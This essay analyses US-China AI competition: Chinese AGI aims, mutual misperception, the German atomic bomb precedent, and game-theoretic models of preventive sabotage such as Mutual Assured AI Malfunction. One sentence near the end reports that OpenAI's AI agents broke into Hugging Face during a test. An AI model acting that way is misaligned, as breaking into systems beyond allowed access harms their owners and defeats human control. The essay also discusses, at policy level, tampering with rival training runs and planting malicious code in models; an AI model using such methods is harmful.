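China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that the country's AI work should be oriented toward applications. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" program. The guidelines call for adoption of new AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but they set no numerical targets for the capabilities of Chinese models.

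The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AGI gets very little of this attention. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) describes a draft in which China would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" alongside work on robots, agents and several other kinds of AI. The plan's entry on AI as a frontier technology covers chips, software, algorithms and data but not general intelligence, though its entry on brain science proposes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

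Spending is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost many industries, not AGI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, roughly four and a half times as much per year. But Chan attributes much of the difference to American export controls and scarcer capital. China might therefore be unable to spend much more even if it badly wanted AGI.

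Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chip is better evidence because Beijing had a choice. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes how the Chinese government required companies to get approval to buy H200s even after Washington had allowed their sale. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought AGI would decide everything, would probably have wanted those chips at once. Beijing seems to have cared more about finding customers for Chinese chipmakers. It could also have been preparing for a longer race, in which relying on American chips would be a weakness.

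People who think China is racing can point to its companies and its government. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. The state is helping to build the computing power they would need. The new plan includes very large computing clusters, government purchases of computing services and what it calls extraordinary measures to overcome export controls on chips. Chan compares the chip effort to the Manhattan Project.

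The Jamestown Foundation (2025) traces official interest in general AI to a 2017 national plan that sought AI with "strong generalization capabilities". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in machine learning a system generalizes if it works on data it wasn't trained on, which every developer wants. The mention of AGI in the 2026 plan is stronger evidence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first in any consequential national policy document.

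China's aims could also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the country's AI policy has swung between control and growth as leaders revised their view of China's technological and economic position. A shock like an American breakthrough could therefore change the policy again. Data centers built for AI Plus can train models as well as run them. The plan's national computing network, meant to send work to data centers with spare capacity, might also help officials direct compute to a project they favored. They could order this in a day, but getting more chips would take longer.

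China's public plans for AI diffusion are good evidence that it wants diffusion, but they do little to settle whether it also has a secret AGI program, because Beijing would publish them either way. Private conversations can also be weak evidence. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said AGI was not driving Party policy. The expert may well be right, but he is one unnamed person who was speaking to foreigners at a meeting intended to improve relations.

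CNAS concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. That seems about right for 2026. Nobody has produced good public evidence of a Chinese crash program for AGI, and the H200 decision is evidence against one. But analysts who say Beijing has no interest in AGI are relying on documents from before March 2026.

### How Chinese readers see American aims

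CNAS (2019) found that Chinese government organizations routinely translated and analyzed American government and think tank reports on AI. It urged Washington to do the same with Chinese reports. But American documents come from many authors who disagree with one another, and a diligent reader can see more common purpose in them than exists.

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, may have misjudged what the United States wants from AI. His chapter in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), says that the United States has been laying the groundwork for AGI since a 2016 White House report and now treats it as the ultimate goal of technological innovation. He says China spreads AI through its economy as a kind of infrastructure. But the 2016 report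 concluded that general AI was at least decades away and that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

Lu also places the AI Action Plan of July 2025 in this sequence. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and it sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Much of it, though, concerns deregulation, data centers, exports and AI adoption, which is fairly similar to what China is doing. Chorzempa finds striking similarities between the American plan and the Chinese Five-Year Plan, which has military language of its own. Lu writes that Chinese strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI, but that was no longer true when the collection appeared in June 2026. American analysts who rely on Chinese scholars to describe Chinese policy could make the same mistake.

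The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI came from a commission that advises Congress and can't commit the government to anything. But a year later, President Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared that program to the Manhattan Project. Genesis applies AI to scientific research and, as Lu's own description makes fairly clear, isn't a project to build AGI. A Chinese official who had read the commission's report could still understandably conclude that Washington had taken its advice.

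Export controls have probably done the most to shape Chinese views of American aims. American officials present them as a way to keep advanced chips from China's military. Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China in every respect. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, had lent some support to that reading in September 2022, when he said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The United States may want both to limit China's military and to stay ahead in technology, and the controls keep chips from Chinese companies whichever aim matters more.

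The scholars in the Tsinghua collection don't all see Washington the same way. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the center that published it, thinks American policy has moved from governing innovation toward strategic competition. Sun Chenghao thinks both American parties recognize the need to keep engaging with China, and that Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opening. Qi Haotian argues that the military side of the competition is worse than a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favor. If Qi is right, reassurance is likely to help less, because each side's suspicion of the other is partly correct. All of them wrote in English for readers who included Americans, so they may have been more conciliatory than they would be at home.

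American aims became even harder to read in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for coordination to slow the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. An official in Beijing could conclude that Washington was still racing while American companies had grown frightened. But the same official might have read Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, which holds that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Together, the two texts could look like a proposal to slow AI development while keeping America ahead.

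The American and Chinese governments differ even on what to call their new talks on AI. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*.

### Taking a company's goals for a state's

Lu writes that the Stargate Initiative was the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. But President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a privately financed plan for data centers. They announced it at the White House, next to President Trump, so a foreign reader could easily connect Stargate with the order.

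Observers naturally judge a state by its companies, because companies demonstrate their systems in public and talk freely about their goals, while governments keep much of their own work secret. Observers then assume that the government could use whatever a company has built, which is often reasonable. They also assume that the government shares the company's goals, which can make the government look far more ambitious than it is when the company is pursuing superintelligence.

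The best-studied case is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, in March 2016. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's capabilities to American state power. The paper uses this finding to warn that rivals may see close ties between Washington and AI companies where there are few.

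Chinese military publications on AI increased significantly after AlphaGo, according to Wenquan Xiao's doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025). Xiao collected over 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated AlphaGo's effect on them with the synthetic control method. This method compares the case an event affected with a weighted combination of unaffected cases, chosen to match it before the event. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. A closer reading of the texts indicated that their writers took DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

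The estimate holds only if nothing else raised military interest in AI at the same time. That is a strong assumption for 2016, when AI was advancing quickly and the Pentagon was promoting it too. Researchers' publications also don't show what commanders decided. But *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level military seminars about the match soon after it happened, which suggests that the interest went beyond academics. The officers and researchers it discusses were impressed that a machine could handle complex tactics, and thought AI might one day help to command troops. They could draw that lesson without believing that the American military controlled DeepMind.

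Chinese researchers who saw Google as an arm of American power in 2016 were wrong at the time. DeepMind was based in London, and Google, its American parent company, was not a dependable military supplier. In 2018, after employee protests, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The researchers' view would have been less wrong by July 2025, when Google was one of four AI companies with Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest point out that the government can buy strategic capabilities from a company that remains independent.

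Americans reacted to DeepSeek in much the same way. American Affairs recalls that policymakers and business commentators widely called its release in January 2025 a Sputnik moment, the same comparison that Xiao applies to AlphaGo. According to Graylin, Washington tends to see Chinese AI as a single state-run project, but Chinese laboratories spend most of their effort competing with each other. MiniMax, for example, gets roughly 70 percent of its revenue from international customers, and Z.ai gets over 60 percent from systems installed on business customers' premises. Companies also had their own reasons for releasing open models, with Alibaba seeking cloud customers and DeepSeek seeking to attract researchers. Graylin adds that the Chinese government knew little more about DeepSeek's innovations beforehand than the American government did.

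Graylin worked in technology in China for decades and wants the two countries to cooperate, but he concedes that the state can direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. The state has recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Chinese law also requires organizations to assist with intelligence work. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes how the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models and how private companies are ahead of state-owned ones in supplying the tools.

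A Chinese company's new model is fairly good evidence of what the Chinese military will soon be able to use. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing asked for the model or shares the founder's hopes for AGI.

### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies can use a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and more government support. Graylin thinks AI laboratories and their investors are the loudest supporters of the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* calls the race narrative powerful but misleading, and cites a letter from OpenAI to the White House as an example of the narrative.

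The story also spread inside the American government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a few people who had worked at the same think tank and White House office were central to the first export controls on advanced chips, in October 2022. At least one of them had earlier researched risks to human survival. After ChatGPT came out a month later, senior officials grew more concerned about AGI. These officials seem to have been sincere, but a race also brings agencies money and influence, as the missile gap did for the Air Force.

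Chinese officials and companies have similar incentives. A local government that wants money for a data center can describe it in AI Plus terms, and a startup that wants investors or ambitious young researchers can promise AGI. An American who reads both may conclude that China is racing in every area of AI. Commentators get more attention for predicting that one country will win than for explaining how a ministry's budget works.

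Denying that there is a race can also serve the speaker's interests. Chinese scholars who want export controls lifted have reason to tell Americans that China only wants better factories, and so do companies that want to sell chips to China. Their claims may be true, but they are weak evidence because the speakers would probably have made them either way. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. By that standard, Amodei's call to slow down is better evidence of what he believes than Anthropic's earlier call to stay ahead, since a slowdown could cost his company money.

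### The German atomic bomb

The United States began the race for the atomic bomb against Germany, which barely took part. German chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project believed Germany had a head start. It had Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, and some of the best laboratories in the world.

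Germany started a uranium project in 1939. Early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and handed most of the work to a civilian research council. Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that June and asked for far less than a bomb would have required. The project continued as research on a nuclear reactor, with fewer than a hundred scientists at its core. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, employed over 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The last German reactor experiment, in a cellar in Haigerloch in early 1945, never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

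By early 1944, British intelligence had begun to suspect that there was no large German nuclear program. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof, so he sent a team of scientists and soldiers, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 the team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and it confirmed this when it reached the German laboratories the following spring.

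The project went on anyway. The United States was still fighting Japan, and by May 1943 the project's committee had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. Groves and his superiors had spent a huge sum that they would have to justify to Congress. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had seen the German threat as the only good reason to be there, but almost none of his colleagues followed him.

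The Germans had their own misperception. After the war, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, several at first refused to believe it because they had assumed that they were ahead.

Racing may still have been reasonable, at least at the start. Suppose that the Allies in 1941 saw a 5 percent chance of a German bomb, and judged that facing a nuclear-armed Hitler without a bomb of their own would be 100 times as bad as the cost of the project. The expected loss from doing nothing would then be five times the project's cost, and a project that removed the danger would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. Someone who was sure that Germany was ahead had misperceived the situation, but would have supported the same project as someone who thought a German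 bomb was merely possible and was deciding sensibly under uncertainty.

That argument weakened as evidence came in, and by the end of 1944 it could no longer by itself justify the project. It also depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. The first is that the only downside of racing is the money spent, whereas racing to AGI might cause a catastrophe that both countries would suffer. The second is that the rival's behavior doesn't depend on one's own. The Manhattan Project came close to meeting the second condition because Germany didn't know about it.

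In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. Spies supplied much better evidence, and a small Soviet program began within a year. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a top priority. So the American effort to build a bomb before Germany, which wasn't building one, helped start a race with the Soviet Union.

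### How a false belief comes true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Suppose Washington wrongly thinks Beijing is racing to AGI, and responds by restricting chip exports and speeding up American companies. Beijing concludes that the United States wants to dominate it and that AGI must matter more than it had thought. It then starts its own program, which Washington takes as confirmation of its original belief.

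Lewis Fry Richardson's 1930s model of arms races shows how much of a country's overestimate of its rival might come true. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, each country's effort is 10 plus a fraction k of the effort it thinks its rival is making. If k is 0.5 and both countries judge each other's effort correctly, each settles at 20. In a second case, Washington always overestimates Beijing's effort by 10, while Beijing judges Washington's correctly.

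| Fraction k | Each country's effort with correct beliefs | What Washington first believes of Beijing | Where Washington ends up | Where Beijing ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 60 | 72 | 68 |

When Washington overestimates Beijing's effort, Beijing's actual effort rises by k²/(1 − k²) times the error, where k is how strongly each country reacts to the other. If both react mildly, Beijing's effort rises only part of the way to Washington's original estimate. If k is above about 0.71, it ends up exceeding that estimate. Nobody knows what k is for AI, though a shortage of chips would probably keep China's short-term reaction small, however alarmed its leaders were.

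Richardson's model covers effort, but aims can also change, and a change in aims is harder to undo. In the earlier example, two governments each thought the other reckless, but neither's real view of the danger changed. They could therefore have stopped racing if each had understood the other and known that it was understood. But if American pressure persuades Beijing that it wants to reach AGI first, Washington's belief that Beijing wants this becomes correct, and there is no mistake left to clear up. Patell and Guest describe a related problem for American reassurances. Even if Beijing believes that Washington does not want to dominate it now, it may expect American aims to become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

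The record shows some signs of this process. Chinese military publications on AI increased after a British laboratory's program won a board game. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan argues that two waves of American controls turned that goal into an urgent national effort. In 2026, AGI entered a major Chinese plan, after American politicians and companies had said for years that China was racing toward it.

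The last of these could have another explanation. AI improved enormously between 2021 and 2026, so Chinese planners may have added AGI because it had begun to look achievable, and they might have done so even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

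## When fear of a rival's breakthrough leads to sabotage or attack

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can try to stop the rival instead of racing it. It could corrupt the rival's training runs, cut power to its data centers or bomb them. These would be preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival that seems about to strike.

States have carried out preventive attacks on nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts believe the United States and Israel created, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. In June 2025, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do.

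### The action threshold

Suppose that Washington is building an advanced model and Beijing is deciding whether to attack the data centers. Beijing puts the probability of an American breakthrough at p. A breakthrough would cost Beijing L, and an attack would cost it K, including any retaliation. If Beijing does nothing, it expects to lose p × L. If it attacks, it loses K. It therefore attacks if p × L is greater than K, so its action threshold is

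p* = K/L

Suppose the harm to Beijing would be 100 from an American breakthrough (L) and 20 from attacking to prevent one (K). Beijing then attacks once it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 0.2. If Washington thinks K is 50, perhaps because it overestimates how much its threats of retaliation have impressed Beijing, it expects a threshold of 0.5. It starts a training run that raises Beijing's estimate to 0.3, thinking this is safe, and Beijing attacks. Washington could make this mistake even if it predicted Beijing's estimate perfectly. It would also make it if it knew K but thought L was only 40.

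The formula holds only if an attack always works. If it works with probability s, the threshold rises to K/(s × L). For a cyberattack, K might be 2 and the chance of stopping the project 25 percent, which makes it worthwhile above 2/(0.25 × 100), or 8 percent. A missile strike that always works, with a K of 20, is better than the cyberattack only above 24 percent. Washington then has to guess two thresholds, because Beijing would do nothing below 8 percent, try hacking between 8 and 24, and launch missiles above 24.

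It would help if Beijing announced what would lead it to attack, but there is no agreed point at which a system counts as AGI. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, the political scientist Karl Mueller uses the term for a broad range of possible systems and isn't committed to one definition. If Beijing said it would attack at a 20 percent chance of American AGI, Washington would still have to guess what Beijing meant by AGI and what evidence would convince it that the chance had reached 20 percent. A threshold based on something measurable, such as the compute used in a training run, would be clearer, but better algorithms would soon let Washington reach the same capability with less compute.

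Washington could also exploit the lack of a clear line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes "salami-slicing", in which the United States adds a little computing capacity at a time so that no single step prompts China to intervene. This could mislead Washington too. Suppose Beijing will attack once its estimate of the risk passes 20 percent, and each step raises that estimate by one percentage point from zero. After twenty steps without a response, Washington might conclude that such steps are safe, and then the twenty-first, which looks just like the others, would bring an attack.

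Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, replies that an ambiguous threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that no NATO country would do so. He adds that China could show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage. But while both sides can usually see when an aircraft has crossed a border, the victim of sabotage may think its training run failed because of a bug and miss the warning.

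Sarah Kreps thinks this ambiguity is the main danger. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she expects a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities to create more risk of miscalculation than the arrival of AGI itself.

### Attacking without proof

The threshold formula takes Beijing's estimate as given. But that estimate should depend on how tempted Washington is to start a secret project, and Washington's temptation depends on how likely Beijing is to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyze the two decisions together. Their model is about military power in general, not AI, and works in these steps:

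1. A state secretly decides whether to invest in a capability that would shift the balance of power.
2. Its rival looks for evidence. It may find proof of an investment, but it may also miss one.
3. The rival decides whether to attack.
4. If the rival doesn't attack and there was an investment, the balance shifts and the rival has to accept worse terms.

Debs and Monteiro find that war becomes possible when a state's investments in new power can escape detection. The state may then hope to present that power as an accomplished fact, and its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. If the rival could always see the investment, there would be no war, because the state would know that investing meant being attacked and so wouldn't invest.

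A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how often such attacks could be mistaken. Beijing's L is 100 and its K is 20, as before. A secret project takes 15 from Washington's payoff and adds 100 if Beijing doesn't attack. An attack takes away 40, whether or not Washington has a project. Beijing finds proof of half of all projects and never finds false proof.

Neither government can settle on a fixed policy. If Beijing never attacked without proof, Washington would gamble on a secret project. But if Washington always had a project, Beijing would always attack, so the project would be a waste of money. In equilibrium, Washington starts a project one time in three. When Beijing finds no proof, its estimate that there is a project is then exactly 0.2, its action threshold. It attacks in half of these cases, which is just often enough to make Washington indifferent about starting a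 project. In 120 such situations, this is what happens on average:

| | Beijing finds proof and attacks | Beijing finds no proof but attacks | Beijing doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington has a project | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Washington has no project | 0 | 40 | 40 |

In 40 of Beijing's 70 attacks, there is no breakthrough to stop, yet neither government has misperceived anything. Beijing knows that an attack without proof has an 80 percent chance of being a mistake, but it accepts that risk because a rival's breakthrough would harm it five times as much as attacking would.

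The problem gets worse when Beijing loses less by attacking. If K falls to 10, Washington starts fewer projects, but mistaken attacks rise from 33 percent of situations to 41 percent. In Debs and Monteiro's model, too, more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. Better detection can remove the problem. If Beijing could find proof of more than about 61 percent of projects, Washington would do best never to start one, and Beijing would never need to attack. But this result assumes there are no false alarms, and real indicators of AI progress would certainly produce them.

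Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their case. Inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, so the lack of proof in 2002 didn't reassure Washington. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders feared that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists, which raised their estimate of the harm a nuclear-armed Iraq could do. They also expected a cheap war, which the White House budget director suggested would cost $50 to $60 billion. Both beliefs made them willing to attack on weaker evidence. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said of the evidence that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud".

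United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the United States invaded later that month. American investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991. Saddam Hussein had been trying to persuade the United States that he had no forbidden weapons while keeping Iran unsure, and American officials took behavior meant to worry Iran as evidence of guilt.

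The case fits Debs and Monteiro's model only partly. The model explains why a government might go to war on weak evidence, but American leaders seem to have thought their evidence was strong. In the model, an attacker without proof is uncertain but estimates the odds correctly. American intelligence agencies, however, had stated their mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs with high confidence, so this was a misperception. American leaders also misjudged K, since direct military spending on the war eventually passed $800 billion. David Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argues that explaining the war requires accounting for both governments' biases as well as their incentives. Some scholars doubt that weapons were the main reason for the war.

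### The fear of being attacked first

A state building advanced AI might strike first if it expects a preventive attack. Thomas Schelling used his story of the armed householder and the burglar, which Baliga and Sjöström later built on, to explain how this could happen between nuclear powers. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considers two countries that both prefer peace but would each rather strike first than be struck, so mutual fear alone could lead to an attack.

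The danger depends on the advantage of striking first. Suppose Washington would suffer 100 units of harm if China struck first, 60 if Washington struck first, and none if neither did. Washington should strike if it puts the chance of a Chinese attack above 60 percent. If it protects its forces well enough to reduce the harm from a Chinese first strike to 65, the threshold rises to about 92 percent. Schelling thought that protecting a country's weapons could make war less likely, because a country whose weapons would survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

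Cyberattacks may tempt states more strongly to strike first. A hacker with secret access to a data center can lose it as soon as the owner finds and fixes the weakness. If Beijing had planted malicious code in an American training cluster and believed the Americans were about to find it, Beijing would have to use the code soon or lose the chance. It might then attack on an estimate of p that would otherwise have made it wait.

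### Promises that a stronger state could break

Better intelligence could prevent many of these attacks. But in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell shows how a coming shift in power can cause war even when both sides have complete information.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are dividing something worth 100, such as influence in Asia. If they fought today, Beijing would have a 60 percent chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 10. Beijing therefore expects 50 from a war and Washington expects 30. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives Beijing between 50 and 70.

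If an American breakthrough next year will cut Beijing's chance of winning to 10 percent, Washington will then expect 80 from a war and won't settle for less, leaving Beijing at most 20. Beijing can expect 50 if it fights now. Both governments would be better off if Beijing got 55 permanently, but nothing would make Washington keep that promise once it was stronger. If Washington could hand over only 10 of the 100 before the breakthrough, Beijing would still end up with at most 29, less than it expects from fighting now.

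In this example, Beijing fights if the breakthrough would cut its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. The threshold is 20 points because the two sides would lose a combined 20 by going to war, out of the 100 they are dividing. A smaller shift leaves room for a deal that both will still want to keep afterward. A deal is also easier to reach when war would be more destructive, because both sides have more to lose by fighting.

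Debs and Monteiro point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If a rival can see the investment and threaten war over it, the state will usually hold back. So Powell's problem is most serious when the shift would happen whatever the government did, for instance because AI was gradually making the whole economy more productive. Washington could cancel a single huge training run, but it could not so easily stop every American company from using AI.

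Delaney considers whether Washington could make a believable promise of restraint. It might build a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments or helping anyone create an AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. He also notes that even with a decisive strategic advantage, Washington might not find it worthwhile to crush China, since it would lose trade and could still face some risk of nuclear retaliation. That would give Beijing a reason to expect restraint even if it didn't trust an American promise.

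### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. States would therefore sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, and a state that expected sabotage would not make such a bid. The three authors call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

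The proposed sabotage starts quietly and can escalate. Spies first learn what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers can then tamper with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If this fails, the attacker can openly launch cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

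For this to work, each state has to know roughly how advanced its rival's projects are, distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI, and see whether the rival is putting its projects out of reach of sabotage or attack. The concerns about false alarms and missed warnings raised in AI Frontiers apply to all three judgments.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is harder to carry out than nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack it could hardly fail to notice. Under MAIM, a country has to act on a forecast of what an AI system will be able to do, and attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone and may have nuclear weapons.

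*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks this underestimates what China could do. AI chips are concentrated at a few sites that are fairly easy to damage, and China could plant malicious code in an American model, or claim that it had, which might make the American military afraid to use the model. But Delaney's ways to overcome hardened defenses include a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics over a wide area, and this somewhat supports the RAND objection.

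Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three premises and gives a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | One reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70 percent | Superintelligence might not overcome China's nuclear deterrent |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by stealing or copying American models |
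| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 percent | American leaders may think China is bluffing, or continue in underground data centers |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM restrains the United States. The result is sensitive to small changes. It would be 15 percent if each probability were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher. Delaney's numbers also imply a 17 percent chance that China's attacks delay American AI but the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is the most likely to lead to war, and its probability is not much lower than that of the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for.

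For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the builder and China as the attacker, but he points out that Russia may have more reason to attack. China can hope to catch up with the United States, while Russia has little chance of competing any other way. If the American government worked out only China's threshold for attacking, it could overlook the rival more likely to attack.

### A model in which both sides sabotage

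*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. They get the highest economic growth if both cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and its equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

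That result requires each country to gain from sabotaging a rival that cooperates, which isn't obvious. In an example that is not from Root, each country's economy would grow by 10 if both cooperated. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 1 and its victim's by 4, so a country that cared only about its own growth would never sabotage. But a country may also value being ahead. If both countries value each point of lead at more than a third of a point of growth, sabotage is the best choice for each whatever the other does, so both sabotage and grow by 5 instead of 10. A government that believes AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage will value a lead very highly, so this belief alone could turn peaceful competition into mutual sabotage.

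Root then adds three complications and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The first is the arrival of "wonder weapons", RAND's term in *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) for weapons that could overwhelm intelligence systems, information ecosystems and cyber defenses. The second is the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. The third is repeated play. This finding is more surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. It may not help in an AI race if the winner's breakthrough leaves the loser unable to retaliate.

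In the last version, Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control over AI and the spread of AI to other actors. These can create conditions for cooperation. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared danger turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The disagreement among these analyses is mostly about payoffs.

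Like the earlier models, Root's games treat each country as a single player. This simplification matters more for sabotage than for racing, because a government may mistake a company's actions for those of a rival state. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the American company Hugging Face during a test. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might have concluded that Washington had begun to sabotage it, and retaliated.

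### Grounds for expecting restraint

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways AGI could lead to preventive war and judge the probability low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

This reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which a country that is behind attacks the leader. But it makes sense in terms of the threshold. A state that already had AGI might expect it to help win a war, which would lower K. It would also know from experience that AGI was possible and what it could do, while a state attacking to prevent the first AGI would have to rely on forecasts. If Burdette and Demelash are right, China might be in more danger just after an American breakthrough than the United States was just before it.

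History also offers some reassurance, since fear of a rival's breakthrough has not always led to an attack. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Five years later, during border fighting with China, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack its nuclear sites, but they never did. Both superpowers accepted a nuclear-armed China even though they had far more nuclear weapons.

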